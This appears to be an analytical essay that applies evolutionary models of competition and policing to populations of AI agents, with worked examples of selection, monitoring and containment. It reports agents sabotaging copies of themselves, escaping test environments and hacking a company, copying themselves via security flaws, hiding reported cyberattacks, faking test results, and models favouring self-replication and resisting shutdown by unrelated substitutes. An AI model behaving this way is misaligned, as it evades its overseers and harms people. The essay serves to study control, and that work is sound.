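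Hendrycks believes competition will overwhelm whatever control developers have. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must propagate more than others. AI systems meet all three, and Hendrycks argues that selection usually favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that increases a system's own propagation at the expense of others. A system can behave this way without selfish intent, as a lion does when it kills another male's cubs.

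Some of Hendrycks's examples involve inflated scores. An AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the course. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered their emissions only during the official test. He expects AI systems to spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful, since people reward the answers they believe to be right.

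A developer could correct some of this within its own laboratory, but Hendrycks worries more about competition between developers. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy it. The first firm has repressed lawbreaking among versions of its own agent, but the behaviour still spreads through other firms. Hendrycks thinks suspending competition between firms would take unprecedented global coordination.

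Hendrycks also proposes that AI systems restrain one another, in what he calls an AI Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. With human help, cooperating systems would band together against any that sought power. This would be policing in Frank's sense. Hendrycks warns that it would be useless if one system became stronger than all the rest combined, and disastrous if the cooperating systems colluded against people.

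The three conditions are not enough to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Web browsers meet them, as he himself explains, and so do dog breeds. When the conditions hold, some traits will spread, but which traits spread depends on what makes a variant propagate.

### Breeding or going feral

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) answer Hendrycks on this point by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals, where people decide which animals breed. They argue that companies, regulators and customers all favour obedient and helpful systems, so selection is making AI the opposite of selfish. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

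In Frank's article, domestication means that hosts reduce competition among their microbes, whereas a breeder who domesticates animals may increase competition by choosing winners. An essay published by Human Progress notes that people bred pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression towards other animals, though not towards their owners. An AI system could likewise be obedient to its developer and ruthless towards other systems, if ruthless systems scored best.

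In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. Its abstract distinguishes breeder scenarios, where people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and control erodes. They write that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone designing them.

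No one in the dispute denies that ecosystem evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is. Their test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a changed version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues say that it brings AI closer to an ecosystem, partly because the agents also improve the system's ability to write code.

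Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still selective breeding. The agents reproduce largely according to their scores on two tests that people chose: SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. None of the agents copies itself outside the experiment.

Boudry is right that people set the standard, but the program picks each parent. The trait under selection also produces the next variants, whereas breeding a cow for milk doesn't make it better at breeding cows. Either way, the machine doesn't repress competition. It copies agents mostly for their scores, so an agent that found a way to fake its test results would leave more descendants, even though people wrote the tests.

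### Who controls the breeders?

Müller and colleagues also doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison. Farmers select animals for traits such as the colour of their fur or the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easily people can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that their control depends on. Boudry answers that people have bred chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a coding agent works with software, and most controls on AI systems are software too.

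The two sides also disagree about what happens when nobody controls the breeding centrally. Some developers publish their models' parameters, which anyone can then copy and modify. Müller and colleagues think this is more like ecology than husbandry, because many users and competitors decide which variants spread. Even if a company selects for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement or the ability to get past filters.

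Boudry says that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners shaped crops and dogs this way, and their varied tastes made it less likely that one type would take over. If people build an AI system to be addictive, the harm it does comes from human motives, as it does with cigarettes.

This distinction matters for assigning blame, but much less for repressing competition. A developer can equalize prospects only among versions whose copying it controls, and once a model's parameters are public, it cannot control which variants others copy. The Human Progress essay defines domestication by control over reproduction, and so counts house cats as only partly domesticated, because most of them roam. Published models are similar in that their owners select some variants, but no one can restrain them all.

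In *Reply to Boudry*, a response to a commentary in PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour alone and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 100,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. If people use the model ten million times a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

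They add that deception gives a system leverage over people, and cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to or by exploiting security flaws. They accept that this copying isn't yet evolution, but say it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Because the survival of society may be at stake, they want regulators to act before there is scientific certainty.

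Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that such precaution ignores what people lose by doing without a technology, citing opposition to nuclear power. He also points out that breeders have always judged by appearance, and that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a developer can release a faulty model to millions of users at once, whereas a breeder's mistake affects one litter at a time.

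His main argument is that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. A moth with false eyes on its wings does gain by fooling birds, because its genes spread when it survives. The model's deceptive answers only imitate the people who wrote its training data.

Whether Boudry is right depends on what the developer does with a deployed model's conversations. If it ignores them, a successful deception has no effect on later models. But if it trains the next model on the conversations that users rated highly, answers that pleased them by misleading them are more likely to be passed on. Boudry himself says that the demand for agreeable systems has made them annoyingly sycophantic, which suggests that this feedback already happens in a mild form. He also says that developers retrain models when they catch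 them deceiving people, but this removes only the deception that they catch.

The same problem affects attempts to eliminate an escaped system. Müller and colleagues compare the problem to antibiotic resistance, since any control that isn't fully effective favours whatever evades it. Suppose a million copies of an agent are spreading, and one in a thousand has a trait that hides it completely. A purge that destroys 99% of the others leaves about 1,000 hidden copies and 10,000 ordinary ones, so the trait's share rises from 0.1% to 9%, and a second purge raises it to about 91%.

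Boudry accepts this and expects that people could not eliminate feral AI. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting feral ones. One reader of his second essay thought him complacent and pointed to the agents that had broken out of an isolated test environment at OpenAI and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That case shows that blocking can fail, but not that agents evolve in the wild, which would require them to leave copies that inherit whatever made them succeed.

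Boudry supports the ban that Müller and colleagues propose on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides are close on policy. Müller and colleagues go further. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, they want human control over the reproduction of AI to be centralized, "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds for it. A ban on self-replication would block one route to propagation, as a host does when it stops its microbes from moving. But it wouldn't equalize prospects among the versions that a developer breeds, and a firm that obeyed it could still make those versions compete in its own laboratory.

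### Sharing an evolutionary fate

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has considered a more complete alignment, in which people and AI reproduce together. Separate units have repeatedly combined into larger individuals during evolution, as when two microbes fused to form the ancestor of all complex cells. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that humans and AI could unite in a similar way, and he and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier have since developed the idea further. The idea is still speculative, as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* acknowledges.

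Rainey's central requirement is that children inherit the interactions between people and AI that affect reproduction. Children already resemble their parents genetically, so it would be enough to copy the algorithms from the parents' AI devices to the children's. Customs could impose this arrangement from outside, so it wouldn't have to arise naturally. Human-AI pairs would then vary in success and pass on what made them succeed.

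In the model, how much an AI gains by helping a family depends on whether it can spread in other ways. Suppose an assistant passes only from parents to children, and one version helps a family raise three children instead of two. That version leaves three copies instead of two, a gain of 50%. Now suppose strangers also copy the assistant if they like it, which adds 20 copies. Helping the family then raises its total only from 22 to 23, and a version that won over two more strangers at the family's expense would do better. Insects' microbes can spread only through the eggs, and families would need a similar restriction on their assistants.

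Present AI systems are far from sharing their users' reproductive prospects. A company can replace the model on everyone's device in a day, and an assistant's spread depends far more on its popularity with customers than on how many children they have. Hendrycks considers a looser symbiosis between humans and AI, like that between corals and the algae inside them, which give the coral up to 90% of the organic material they make. He thinks that people would have to impose it artificially and that selection would push against it, because advanced AI systems could work more efficiently without humans.

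Even a complete union would align the AI with only one human interest. An assistant that spread only through its family's children would gain by increasing their number, whether or not this improved anyone's life.

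## Which assumptions of the models fail for populations of AI systems?

Frank's results about restraint and policing hold for populations that meet certain conditions. Genes, cells and insects meet most of these conditions so reliably that biologists seldom need to mention them. AI systems often fail to meet them, as the table shows.

| Condition in the models | How it stands for AI systems |
|---|---|
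| Members differ in ways that their copies inherit | Holds for different versions of a model and for agents that pass on notes or tools, but not for ordinary running copies |
| Some members leave more copies than others | Most running copies leave none |
| Relatedness predicts how far members restrain themselves | Identical copies have r near 1, but their tasks and rewards can set them against each other |
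| The enforcer gains from the group's output | Developers do, but may gain more by beating rival firms |
| The enforcer can detect competitiveness | Developers have to infer it from behaviour |
| Enforcement covers every route to unequal success | Copies can spread by routes the developer doesn't control |
| A member's interests track its propagation | Training can produce goals that have nothing to do with leaving copies |
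| The group's success is the outcome of interest | People outside the group may lose by it |

### Copies that leave no copies

When thousands of people use an AI model at once, it runs as thousands of instances, separate running copies of the same parameters. Instances give different answers because users ask for different things and because the program picks its words partly at random. These differences don't alter the parameters, and most instances end with the conversation. An instance that took computing time from others would leave no more copies than they do, so selection can't favour it. In this respect instances resemble an animal's skin cells, which pass nothing on to the animal's offspring.

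Selection can still act among versions of a model, because a developer keeps some and drops others. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

Instances can also form an evolving population if later instances inherit something from them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists tools, accumulated knowledge and permissions among the things a lineage of agents can keep. Suppose a thousand agents with the same parameters write notes on how they work, and a company gives each new agent the notes of whichever agent finished its tasks fastest. If that agent wrote that it finished sooner after cancelling other agents' jobs, many agents may soon have that note, although nobody has retrained the model.

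The same work argues that dangerous abilities persist indefinitely once they enter a lineage, because evolution favours only more capable variants. That seems too strong for agents that people manage, since a company can delete a tool or withdraw a permission, although it has to know which one to remove. Thirty tools can form more than a billion combinations, and a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with another. Rana and Singh therefore want regulators to assess whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as whether the model itself is capable or deceptive.

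Unlike organisms, AI systems can also pass on acquired traits and can improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Frank's method assumes that mutations are small and that competitiveness and policing vary independently, but a programmer, or an agent that rewrites its successor, can change both at once by any amount.

This can make cooperation easier to start. The behaviour in the earlier example helps a group only if at least two members adopt it, so it died out among strangers because each mutant was alone. A developer can give it to every member in one update. But a faulty update can remove restraint from all of them just as quickly.

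### What relatedness means for copies

If some groups run one version of a model and other groups run another, the members of each group are identical and r is 1. If every agent ran the same version, r would be undefined, because it is a slope and the agents would not differ.

At a relatedness of 0.99, Frank's first model predicts a competitiveness of 0.01, and policing could spread only if it lowered the fitness of the individuals doing it by less than 0.01. Identical copies should therefore hardly compete and not need policing. In Kanchi's experiment, however, agents sabotaged copies of the same AI model when their reward depended only on the difference in scores.

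The reward explains part of this. Each copy receives 50 whether both finish their work and score 100 or ruin each other's work and score 0. Even perfect correlation gives them no reason for restraint, because shared losses don't affect their reward. Frank's model likewise predicts no cooperation among animals that compete only with members of their own group.

The rest depends on what r measures. For Frank, it describes how behaviour correlates within groups, whatever the cause. Shared parameters are one cause, and different instructions can undo the correlation. Suppose agents work in groups of ten, and that half the variation in their competitiveness comes from the model their group runs and half from instructions that each agent receives separately. The correlation between two members is then 0.5, and

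r = 1/10 + (9/10)(0.5) = 0.55

Competitiveness settles at 0.45, and policing can spread at any cost below that. These copies share every parameter, but in the model they behave almost like full siblings.

This calculation applies only if the instructions pass to later agents along with the parameters. If the developer carries forward the parameters alone, selection acts on how a model responds to instructions, and r among its copies is 1 again. Selection between teams would then favour models whose copies ignore an instruction to compete. But this selection would take many generations to work, and until then the copies may fight whenever somebody rewards fighting.

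Frank also allows competitiveness and policing to have different correlations, r_z and r_a. The policing level then becomes

a* = 1/c − r_z/[r_a(1 − r_z)]

In the earlier example with c at 0.2 and both correlations at 0.78, policing stopped at about 0.45. If r_a is 1 instead, policing is complete. Copies might fit the second case if their tasks made some of them more competitive than others while their shared training led them all to report cheating equally often. Every copy in a group would then police as much as the others, so none would fall behind by policing.

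None of these correlations determines how much one copy's success matters to another. Frank separates correlated behaviour from correlated interests, which matter when an actor helps a recipient that does nothing in return. The actor then helps if

vB > C

where B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the loss to the actor, and *v* is the value that the actor places on the recipient's success relative to its own. In biology, genetic similarity sets v. Frank says that outside biology no theory gives an absolute basis for choosing it.

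Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, show that training can easily change something like v. They trained five models on short dialogues that stated what the word "I" referred to, such as the model's parameters, its goal or the single running instance, but expressed no preferences. Before training, fewer than 1% of responses described an identical copy as "me". After training, 70% of responses did so in models that had learned to identify with their parameters, and none did in models that had learned to identify with the running instance.

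Researchers asked models to approve a plan to shut them down and give their work to a substitute. Models trained to identify with their parameters approved in 74% of cases when the substitute was an identical copy and in 18% when it was an unrelated model. Models without this training approved in 47% and 58% of cases, respectively. These were answers to written scenarios, so they don't show what a model would give up to help a copy. But they suggest that similarity between parameters is a poor guide to regard between copies, because approval rates differed even though every model's copies were identical to it.

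### What developers gain by enforcing

In Frank's models, enforcers gain because their group produces more. A developer gains in the same way from a better model, but it also competes with other developers. Suppose two firms are racing to release a model, and the first earns 100 while the other earns 40. Careful checks for harmful competition among agents delay a release, but a firm that skips them loses 20 to faults later. If both firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first.

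| | Rival checks | Rival skips the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm checks | 70 | 40 |
| Firm skips the checks | 80 | 50 |

Each firm does better by skipping the checks, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 70. They are in the same position as the herders, although each would have been a good enforcer without a rival. Müller and colleagues, in a passage Boudry quotes, warn that markets can select for speed of release over safety.

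Boudry replies by citing the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed firms towards better alignment because customers and developers both want systems that do as they are told. In the example, both firms would run the checks if customers paid more than 10 extra for a model that had passed them. Whether customers would pay that depends on whether they can tell which models have passed, and on how much less useful the checks make a model. Müller and colleagues expect a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it.

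Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to others. A rule that bound both firms would remove the advantage of skipping the checks, but it would need its own enforcer.

### What developers can detect

Policing in Frank's model directly removes a fraction of competition, as if the police could always recognise it. Developers have to judge from behaviour whether AI systems are competing, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. A version that leaves its rivals alone may be restrained, or it may never have had a chance to gain by harming them.

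Insects face a similar difficulty. Honeybee workers judge eggs by their smell, which works well enough to keep most colonies cooperative, though it fails with the Cape honeybee. So detection doesn't have to be perfect, but errors make it more wasteful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 versions are competitive, and a test catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A developer who discards every flagged version also loses about 50 harmless ones, and the share of competitive versions falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

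That is a large improvement for one round. But repeating the same test may achieve little, because the one remaining competitive version has already passed it. If it passed because of something its descendants inherit, the developer needs a different test.

### Routes that enforcement misses

Repression has to cover every way one member can leave more copies than another. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, compares AI systems with the body. The body has separate controls on how much a line of cells multiplies and on whether it can contribute to eggs or sperm. A cancer can't pass into an animal's offspring, but it can still multiply until it kills the animal. Likewise, a developer's choice of which version becomes the next model doesn't limit how many copies of another version are running today.

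Blocking one way of competing gives an advantage to variants that use another. Müller and colleagues' warning about imperfect control applies here, but whether evasive variants take over depends on how much evasion disadvantages them.

Suppose an ordinary agent leaves one copy per generation through the route its developer permits. An evasive variant spends some of its effort on another route, so it leaves 0.9 copies through the permitted route and 0.3 through the other, or 1.2 in all. If the developer blocks more than two thirds of the copies made through the other route, the variant leaves fewer than one copy in total and declines, even though some copies still get through. But a variant that leaves one copy through the permitted route and any through the other will spread unless the developer closes the other route completely.

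Developers can't yet count on closing them. Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

Removing escaped copies isn't enough if new ones keep escaping, as Cadotte shows with a simple model. Let H be the number of authorized agents and U the number of unauthorized ones. Each generation, H is multiplied by *a*. Each unauthorized agent leaves *b* successors on average, and each authorized agent also produces *e* unauthorized ones. (Cadotte writes *c* for *e*, which here would clash with the cost of policing.) When b is below 1 and a is above 1, unauthorized agents would die out if left to themselves, but in the long run

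U/H = e/(a − b)

Suppose a population of 10,000 authorized agents grows by 10% per generation, and each agent produces an average of 0.01 unauthorized agents in that time (the escape rate e). Monitoring limits each unauthorized agent to an average of half a successor. After 50 generations there are about 1.17 million authorized agents and 19,600 unauthorized ones. If monitoring prevented unauthorized agents from leaving any successors, there would still be about 10,700 of them. Cutting e by a factor of ten, with the original monitoring, would reduce the number to about 2,000.

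This supports the first measure that Müller and colleagues propose in an abstract reprinted by The Living Library. They want to control replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection so that it works against deception. Controlling replication acts on e, whereas hunting down escaped agents acts only on b.

Testing each safeguard separately can also mislead. Cadotte gives an example in which two sets of copying rules each drive a population to extinction, but alternating between them makes it grow. For AI agents, one rule might let those on a company's servers start two copies each on customers' machines, and forbid those on customers' machines to copy themselves. The other rule might do the reverse. Under either rule alone, a population that starts on the company's servers dies out within two generations. If the company switches rules every generation, starting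 with the first, the population doubles each generation.

### Goals that don't follow propagation

Biologists say a gene has an interest in leaving more copies because the genes that exist are mostly those that did so. Frank's models therefore need only one measure of success. An AI agent has at least two, the reward it learns from and the number of copies it leaves. A developer may equalize one among agents without equalizing the other.

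If a developer draws lots to decide which versions to keep, every version has the same prospects. But if the developer trains agents on a reward for ranking above one another, they still learn to sabotage their rivals. If the developer instead trains agents on a fully shared reward but keeps the versions with the highest individual scores, the agents have no reason to learn sabotage. Even so, a version that happens to hinder others will leave more copies. Wang and colleagues used one measure for learning and another for copying in their program, so a developer can set both.

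Boudry thinks present AI systems have no interests of their own for evolution to align. He contrasts the drives of animals, which persist in every situation and include self-preservation, with the narrow, temporary goals that people give to AI systems. Some systems consist of dozens of models that a program starts for a brief task, with no lasting agent behind them. In his essay on evolvable AI, he says a drive for self-preservation has to come from either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

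Hao and Ho's results suggest a third possibility, that a wish to replicate can arise from training that only tells models what they are, without anyone programming the wish or selecting for it. Hao and Ho asked models whether to approve making a complete copy of themselves that would do nothing useful. Models without this training approved 15% of the time, and models trained to identify with their parameters approved 53%. When models could shape a successor, those trained on new self-descriptions tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

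The models in the experiment chose between options in a written scenario, and agents doing real work may not show the same preference. Even so, the result means that a developer can't assume a system's goals will stay unrelated to its propagation just because no selection has linked them, or that selection becomes dangerous only after goals change.

### Selection without any change in the variants

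Suppose a company lets its agents copy themselves under a rule, such as never copying to a machine outside its network. One variant breaks the rule in 1% of its copies, and another in 5%. The second variant makes up 5% of the agents, so the average rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%

It also reproduces 10% faster than the first, perhaps for a reason unrelated to the rule, such as finishing its work sooner. Each variant passes on its own behaviour exactly.

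The ratio of the second variant to the first starts at 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and rises by 10% each generation. After 50 generations it has grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, which is about 117, and reached 6.2. The second variant then makes up about 86% of the agents, and the average rate is

0.14 × 1% + 0.86 × 5% ≈ 4.4%

No agent is more likely to break the rule than its ancestors were. Cadotte gives a general formula for how long the average in such a population stays within a safety limit. If the company had approved the agents because their average was below 2%, the average would exceed that limit in generation 20. If a generation lasts a day, that is less than three weeks.

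Suppose the company now finds and deletes every copy that breaks the rule. This removes 5% of the second variant's copies and only 1% of the first's, but the second still reproduces about 5.6% faster. After 50 generations the average rate of rule-breaking is about 2.8%. Deletion therefore slows the rise, but would stop it only if the second variant's original advantage were below about 4%.

If the company instead made the same number of copies of each agent, the average rate would stay at 1.2%. Equal prospects can therefore keep a population as safe as it was when it was tested, but can't make it safer. The company would also have to give up whatever it gained from copying its fastest agents.

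The calculation assumes a large population and a constant advantage. In a population of only 100 agents, five of them of the second variant, chance would eliminate that variant almost 40% of the time. The advantage might also shrink as the variant became common, for instance if it was fast only because it used machines that other agents left idle.

### A united group and the people outside it

If a developer solves all these problems, the agents in a group will have equal prospects and none will be able to gain at another's expense. They will then have a common interest in the group's success, which may come at the expense of people outside it.

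Repression of competition can remove a check that happened to protect outsiders. For example, ten agents might sell insurance and share the commission equally. If misleading customers adds 10 to the group's commission and costs the customers 50, each agent gains 1, so none has a reason to object. An honest agent would lose 1 by reporting a colleague that misled customers, whereas it would gain by doing so if the agents competed for the highest sales.

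Zarov and colleagues' agents may be an example. They stopped reporting a cyberattack while they trained on a shared reward, although the shared reward may not be the cause. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents cooperated over several days to hack the company Hugging Face.

Cadotte therefore treats human interests as a separate quantity that developers have to define and measure, because agents can obey every rule about reproduction and still make people worse off. The developer of the insurance agents could subtract customers' losses from the commission before dividing it. Misleading customers would then cost the group 40, or 4 for each agent, and equal sharing would give all ten a reason to be honest. But a developer that keeps part of the commission also profits from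 the misleading sales, so it has little reason to subtract those losses unless someone outside the firm makes it pay for them.
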